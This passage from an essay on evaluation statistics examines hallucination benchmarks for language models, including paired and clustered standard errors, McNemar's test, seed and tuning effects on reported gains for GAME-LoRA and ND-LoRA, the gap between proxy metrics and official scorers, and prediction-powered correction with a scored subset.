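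The summarisation gain is also large, at 2.8 standard errors. The dialogue gain is 1.5 standard errors, and the gains on MemoTrap, MC1 and MC2 are about half a standard error each. Miller notes that this formula tends to overstate the error for fractional scores, such as those from MC2. GAME-LoRA's lead over the next-best method, CAD, is less than two standard errors on each of the six benchmarks, although the paper describes its average improvement as 80% better.

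These calculations ignore an advantage of internal comparisons, which is that both models answer the same questions. If they mostly find the same questions hard, much of the chance variation cancels. For a correlation r between their scores on individual questions, Miller's formula is:

SE(paired) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)]

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two versions of one model, the paired standard error is about a third of the unpaired one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller.

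Scores from likelihood proxies also vary less because these proxies don't sample answers. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and using the probability of the right answer instead of grading one sampled answer cuts the variance by two thirds. Small changes in the proxy score can therefore be measured precisely, but that precision doesn't reduce differential error.

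### A paired test on nine questions

GAME-LoRA's MC1 gain, from 25.2% to 26.3%, is about nine of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or 215 right answers instead of 206. Whether nine is a lot depends on how many questions changed in total. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If neither model were better, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Different patterns can produce the same net gain of nine:

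| Questions that became right | Questions that became wrong | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 29 | 20 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 59 | 50 | 9 | 0.44 |

The p-value is the probability of a net change at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally good. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if the result changed on 17 or fewer questions. The paper gives the two totals but not the number of changes, so readers can't run the test. Publishing the result for each question would let them run it and take almost no extra work.

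McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but several of the reworded questions in *No One Size Fits All* can come from one original, and a model that has learned the misconception behind it may fail them all. For such data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The software library *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered calculations like these from the output of common evaluation harnesses.

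A correct standard error on the proxy score covers only part of the uncertainty in a conclusion about the official score. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) builds a statistical model for comparing two systems that accounts for the limited sample, the metric's errors and uncertainty about its error rate. Leaving out the last two treats the proxy as if it were the official scorer.

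### Seeds and harmless changes

Standard errors computed over questions leave out the randomness in training, which comes from the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the data. Retraining the baseline with a different random seed would give a somewhat different score, and a method's gain should be larger than that difference.

The GAME-LoRA paper doesn't make clear whether its main results are averages over several training runs. The caption says that they are averages over three seeds, but the appendix gives a single seed, 42. A smaller table refers to "3 evaluation seeds", which suggests that the seeds varied the testing and not the training. If so, the averages don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

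Comparing two models with no real difference between them shows how much scores vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, using two samples from the same model. A similar test for a training method would compare several baselines that differ only in their seed. If their HaluEval scores varied by 5 points, a gain of 6 from a single run would be weak evidence of improvement. The paper also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If GAME-LoRA's standard errors were even 40% too small, its question-answering gain would be inconclusive in an unpaired test.

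### Several benchmarks and many trials

With six benchmarks, a method that does nothing has a fair chance of appearing to work on at least one. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.8% here. Of GAME-LoRA's six results, only the gains on question answering and summarisation pass this stricter threshold in an unpaired test, with p-values of about 0.1% and 0.5%.

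Tuning is a more serious problem. For each method, Chakrabarti and Balachundar ran about 20 trials with different settings and kept the settings that reduced hallucination most while leaving the knowledge scores roughly unchanged. They don't mention a separate set of questions for choosing the settings, so they may have chosen them using the scores they report.

Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The setting that scores best will, on average, look about 1.9 points better than it is. Choosing it therefore adds error to the tuned method's score but not to the score of a baseline with nothing to tune, so selection is another source of differential error.

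Giving every method about 20 trials makes the comparison between the tuned methods fairer, but GAME-LoRA has more settings to adjust. Its final values include 0.179, 0.352 and 15.99, while its competitors use round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.1. This suggests that GAME-LoRA's settings were searched more finely, but doesn't prove it.

HaluEval is large enough for a team to tune and test on separate items. Tuning on 1,000 of a task's items and testing on the other 9,000 would also reduce the standard error of a score to about half a point. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and splitting them in half would raise the standard error by about 40%, so it may be better to tune on a different benchmark.

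Hu and colleagues disclose that they select model versions by test score. Their method, Faithful Finetuning, trains on HaluEval and tests on TruthfulQA, so the training and test questions are separate. But they evaluate the model repeatedly during training, and in their ablations they report the versions with the highest MC1 and the highest MC2. With one training objective, MC1 was 51.3% for the version with the best MC1 and 49.1% for the version with the best MC2. This 2.2-point difference is about three times the 0.7 points of MC1 that Faithful Finetuning adds to TruthX in their main results.

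### The earlier neural diversity paper

*Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (Chakrabarti and Balachundhar, 2025), an earlier paper from the GAME-LoRA team, tests a related idea. Its method, ND-LoRA, runs several parallel streams through one model, each with its own added matrices, and trains the streams to differ from one another. The experiments use the same base model, training text and six hallucination benchmarks as those on GAME-LoRA.

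Its statistics are better in some respects. It uses McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores and resampling for the others, and it marks which gains are significant. The gains on all three HaluEval tasks and MemoTrap are significant, with p-values below 0.001, but the best MC1 gain, from 25.1% to 26.9%, is not. That gain is about 15 questions, so at least 50 or so answers must have switched between right and wrong for it not to be significant. If GAME-LoRA changed a similar number of answers, its gain of nine questions isn't significant either.

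The paper also shows how much HaluEval scores can change without any new method. When Chakrabarti and Balachundhar varied the size of the added matrices in the ordinary baseline and scaled their strength to match, its summarisation score went from 41% to 46%, 48% and back to 41%. The stated margin for each score is only 1 point, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the changes. This 7-point range is larger than GAME-LoRA's summarisation gain. When they held the strength setting fixed, the scores ranged only from 38% to 41%, and they chose that version as their baseline because it was more stable.

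Another of the paper's significance claims is hard to follow. To test whether diversity between the streams causes the improvement, the researchers copied parts of one stream into another and measured how much performance fell. On summarisation, the score fell by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.0, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.000016 after combining four small experiments. A fall of half a standard error would normally give a p-value of about 0.6. The standard error may refer to something other than the paired difference, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

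The headline figure is an average "hallucination reduction" of 14.6%, which is again a relative gain in score. Calculated from the error rates, the reduction is about 10.9%. The 14.6% figure is also based on the best number of streams for each benchmark, chosen after seeing the results. With four streams throughout, the average relative gain is 12.8%.

Choosing the number of streams for each task has a larger effect on the claim that ND-LoRA preserves knowledge. For Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, the best number is one, which means leaving the new method out. A user who deployed the four-stream model would get these scores instead:

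| Benchmark | Matched baseline | ND-LoRA, four streams |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 34.1% | 45.1% |
| HaluEval, summarisation | 39.4% | 50.2% |
| Natural Questions | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| TriviaQA | 19.1% | 17.2% |
| PopQA | 11.0% | 10.6% |

The same change brought the model's labels closer to chance and made it slightly worse at answering questions from memory. The three memory tests count a refusal as wrong, so lower scores on them don't necessarily mean the model gave more false answers. But they are no evidence that the large gains on HaluEval carried over to what the model writes.

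## How to check a proxy against the official scorer

To check whether a proxy gain also appears in the official score, a team has to score some of the same outputs with both the proxy and the official scorer. Citing a published correlation between the two scores takes less work but is weaker evidence. Such correlations usually come from many different models, and they can be high even if the proxy is wrong about every change a team makes to a single model.

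### Correlation across models and changes within one

Take three invented models and a modified version of each:

| Model | Proxy score | Truthful written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 30% |
| Small, modified | 28% | 28% |
| Medium | 40% | 50% |
| Medium, modified | 43% | 49% |
| Large | 55% | 70% |
| Large, modified | 58% | 67% |

Across the six rows, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98. Yet every modification raised the proxy by 3 points and lowered the share of truthful answers by 1 to 3 points. The correlation is high because the large model scores 30 to 40 points higher than the small one on both measures, and the modifications change the scores too little to affect it much.

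TruthfulQA's MC1 score tends to rise with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that varied most across the models. The rank correlation between this score and MC1 was 0.81 for chat models and 0.70 for base models. Any other measure that improves with capability will therefore tend to correlate with MC1 across models, even if it has nothing to do with misconceptions.

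Conversely, a metric may isolate the intended property within one model but not across models. The Brier score measures the squared distance between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when comparing techniques on one model, but across chat models it has a correlation of 0.955 with plain accuracy. A metric therefore needs separate tests within one model and across models.

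In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, with human ratings of summaries on two datasets. Over all pairs of systems, Kendall's tau was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other. But the papers they surveyed reported an average improvement of only 0.5 ROUGE points, and for pairs of systems no further apart than that, tau was 0.08 and 0, hardly better than chance. These two figures are rough because few pairs were that close and the human ratings were noisy. When systems differed by 5 to 10 points, ROUGE's ranking tended to match the human one. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) reports a similar result for story generation, where two metrics with high correlations across systems were very poor at comparing pairs.

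### Hallucination detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Progress* how much a ranking can change when a better scorer replaces a proxy. They study hallucination detectors, which score each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. Testing a detector requires labels for which answers are actually wrong, and researchers often take these from ROUGE-L, counting an answer as hallucinated if it overlaps too little with the reference answer.

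The team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L, using the common cut-off of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, counting refusals as hallucinations. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. A higher value means the detector separates wrong answers from right ones better, and guessing gets 0.5.

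| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its answer) | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy (uncertainty over sampled answers) | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning of sampled answers varies) | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
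| Eigenscore (internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank (internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| LogDet (internal activations) | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Answer length was the best detector for both models with ROUGE labels, but it dropped to fifth of seven with the judge's labels, and semantic entropy came first. Averaged over the three datasets, the scores of perplexity, Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet on Mistral's answers each fell by between 0.13 and 0.17 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. The declines were milder on Llama's answers, and three of the six published methods scored higher with the judge's labels.

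The headline drop of up to 45.9% is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. It is the fall of 0.268 divided by the lower score. Divided by the higher, ROUGE-based score, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the score a detector would get by guessing. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a drop of 76%.

Length predicted the labels so well because of how ROUGE-L is calculated. The version used here combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 for any answer of six words or more. In one example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A correct 12-word sentence that ends in "1813" scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination.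 In another example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes. A detector that flags long answers will predict such labels very well. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, which may be why its apparent performance dropped so much.

Length carries some real information, because Mistral's wrong answers tend to be longer, like HaluEval's false texts. When the prompt contained example answers, Mistral's average answer length over ten samples scored 0.713 against the judge's labels, higher than Eigenscore's 0.694 and close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

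The same experiments include a real case like the invented table of six models. Adding five example answers to the prompt raised both models' accuracy on all three datasets as measured by ROUGE, but lowered it in five of the six cases as measured by the judge. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 24.2% to 28.1% by ROUGE and fell from 43.2% to 29.2% by the judge. Refusals probably explain much of that fall, since they rose from 139 to 692 out of 3,610 questions. Across all 12 results, the two accuracies still have a correlation of about 0.83, largely because both are higher on TriviaQA than on the other two datasets.

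ROUGE worked well in one setting, where the prompt included examples and Llama's answers resembled the references more closely. Perplexity's average score was 0.783 with ROUGE labels and 0.784 with the judge's, and the scores of the other four detectors compared differed by about 0.03 or less. ROUGE labels would have been good enough for a rough comparison of detectors on these answers, although ROUGE was misleading about whether the examples had improved the answers.

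The judge also makes errors. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, which Janiak and colleagues chose to focus on cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted. The judge agreed with the human graders far better than ROUGE did (0.72 against 0.14). That is a good reason to prefer the judge in such cases, but it doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy over all answers.

### A composite score that failed and proxies that worked

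Combining several plausible measures doesn't guarantee a valid one. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, defines a composite called HalluScore:

HalluScore = (1 − factual error rate)^0.4 × coherence^0.3 × (1 − fabrication rate)^0.3

The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no source in the input or in retrieved documents. On held-out responses from four small models, HalluScore had a correlation of only 0.103 with answer quality, although each of its components looks relevant. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality, which was measured by automated matching to a reference answer. The correlation with human grades is unknown. The correlation with automated matching was −0.208 before Cherif reversed some component scores that had come out backwards on these models. The reported p-value of 0.04 looks too small, because a correlation of 0.103 on 180 test responses would give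 about 0.17.

Other proxies have tracked human grades well. Answer matching, for example, agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. A proxy can also be useful once human ratings have established how far to trust it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested this by shifting weight gradually towards items with high proxy scores and measuring how much the average human rating rose. (This is a different team from the one behind TruthProbe.) For a small shift of size d, they approximate the gain as:

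gain ≈ A√d + Bd

A depends on how strongly proxy and human scores vary together. B measures whether the gain starts to level off as more weight goes to the highest-scoring items. Two proxies with the same overall correlation can have different values of B, so correlation alone doesn't determine what a team gains by optimising one of them.

They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the human gain on the rest. With GPT-4o as the proxy, these predictions were more accurate on summaries, translations and stories than predictions from A alone or an assumption of no gain. When they trained a model, using a reward model in place of human raters, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave. The method covers only gentle optimisation, so it can't show whether a proxy stays reliable when a team optimises heavily against it.

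### Correcting a proxy with a scored subset

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the usual choice as one between a small human-rated sample, which is unbiased but noisy, and a large automatic one, which is less noisy but biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. To compare two methods, a team would:

1. Decide how many official scores it can afford and draw that many questions at random.
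2. Run both methods on these questions and score every output with both the proxy and the official scorer.
3. Average the gap, proxy score minus official score, separately for each method.
4. Subtract each method's average gap from its proxy score on the remaining questions.

In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate for one method is:

corrected score = p̄ − (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − tⱼ)

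Here p̄ is the mean proxy score on the n questions that only the proxy scored, and pⱼ and tⱼ are the proxy and official scores on each of the m questions with both. On average, the estimate equals the official score, however biased the proxy is. Its standard error is:

SE = √[Var(p)/n + Var(p − t)/m]

As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has 2,200 questions and a team draws 200 for official scoring:

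| | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score on 2,000 questions | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Average gap on 200 questions | −10 points | −5 points | +5 points |
| Corrected score | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| 95% interval | 43.6% to 56.4% | 44.6% to 57.4% | −5.4 to 7.4 points |

The interval for the gain uses the change on each question. Suppose that, on the 2,000 questions, the new method turned 220 proxy failures into passes and 100 passes into failures. The net change is 6 points and its variance is 0.156. On the 200 questions, suppose the change in the proxy score was one step higher than the official change on 25 questions, one step lower on 15 and the same on 160. The average gap is then 5 points and its variance is 0.198, which gives:

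SE = √(0.156/2,000 + 0.198/200) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

The proxy alone would have shown a clear improvement of 6 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.7. After the correction, the data are consistent with a moderate gain, no gain or a moderate loss.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 officially scored questions. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each additional judge-scored item reduces the variance without adding bias, but those items shrink only the first term under the root. In the example, officially scoring 1,000 of the 2,200 questions instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about ±3.5 points, which is still too wide to confirm a gain as small as GAME-LoRA's 1.1 points on MC1.

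How much the proxy helps depends on ρ, its correlation with the official score on individual items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of official scores that a corrected analysis is worth, where N is the total number of questions:

effective number = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

This applies to a refined version of the method that gives less informative proxies less weight. If the official result changed on 50 of the 200 questions in the example, ρ² for the changes would be about 0.28, and using the proxy with 200 official scores would give an estimate as precise as 268 official scores alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels without a proxy, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. With HalluScore's correlation of 0.103, 200 labels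 would give the precision of 202.

A correlation across systems can't replace ρ in this formula. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU, a word-overlap metric for translation, had a correlation above 0.9 with human scores across systems but below 0.5 across individual segments.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people on individual items. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge's yes/no verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.81, but uncorrected tests on those verdicts still produced false positives about 37% of the time. The corrected tests stayed close to the 5% expected of a sound test. With enough items, even a small bias in favour of one method looks statistically significant if it isn't corrected.

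### When the correction fails

The correction requires a random sample. Janiak and colleagues' 200 answers, for instance, would be unsuitable because they were chosen for disagreement, and the proxy's average error on such answers differs from its error on the rest. For a comparison of two methods on the same questions, Arawjo also requires official scores for both methods on each sampled question. A team can't measure the proxy's average error on the baseline and apply it to the new method, because that assumes the error is the same for both.

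Teams should not use the sampled items to adjust the proxy. If a team rewrites a judge's prompt after looking at the judge's mistakes on those items, the judge will fit them better than other items, and the estimated gap will be too small. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking and recommends using separate data to develop the judge.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the usual normal approximation gets worse with few labels. Arawjo suggests at least 30 official scores per method, and the accompanying software, evalstats, doesn't report corrected statistics for fewer than 15. Even with 30, a judge might match every official score by luck, which would make the estimated variance of the gap zero and the interval too narrow. To address this, Arawjo provisionally suggests adding two made-up disagreements per method, one in each direction.

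*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that the interval is also valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A team that keeps adding official scores until the interval excludes zero will too often find an improvement where there is none.

The correction moves the estimate towards the official score, which may itself be wrong. If the official scorer is a judge model that accepts too many long answers, the corrected score will have the same bias. Human grading of a further subset can reveal this, but it adds sampling error of its own.

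TruthfulQA suits the procedure because its written and multiple-choice forms share the same questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab data include MC1 results for each question, so a team that can still run the same versions of some of those 150 models could compare these results with newly graded written answers. HaluEval's question-answering task needs an additional step because its labels concern texts that the tested model didn't write. A team could have the model answer the same questions, grade the answers and use the label result on each question as the proxy. Measuring the correlation would show whether the label results are related to the quality of the model's own answers, though it might be too low for them to be useful.

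### What to report

A paper that relies on a proxy should name the scorer, the software version and the prompt, and for a judge model also its exact version and settings. It should give the chance level and the number of items. It should also state how many of each method's outputs were unreadable or abstentions, and whether the scorer counted them as wrong, dropped them or assigned them a label. It should report raw scores alongside any relative change. For example, a paper reporting GAME-LoRA's largest gain should say that HaluEval question-answering accuracy rose from 37.6% to 44.5% on 1,024 items, a gain of 6.9 points or 18% of the baseline score, with chance at 50%. It should then give the share of valid labels for each model.

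If the team checked the proxy against official scores, readers also need to know how it sampled the items, who or what graded them, the average gap between proxy and official scores for each method, and the item-level correlation. Arawjo's checklist adds the agreement between human raters and the effective number of labels. Publishing both scores for every sampled item would let others repeat the correction.

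The name of the metric should describe the calculation:

| Calculation | Accurate name |
|---|---|
| One minus MC1 | Share of questions where a listed false answer scored at least as high as the best true one |
| One minus MC2 | False answers' share of the probability on the listed answers |
| One minus HaluEval accuracy | Labelling error on ready-made texts |
| Wrong answers divided by all answers that were not right | Share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer |

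These names are clumsy in a table heading, so a paper can use "MC1 error" or "HaluEval label error" there if the text defines those labels. "Hallucination rate" is suitable for a score based on checking what the model wrote, if the paper also states what counts as a hallucination and what the denominator is.
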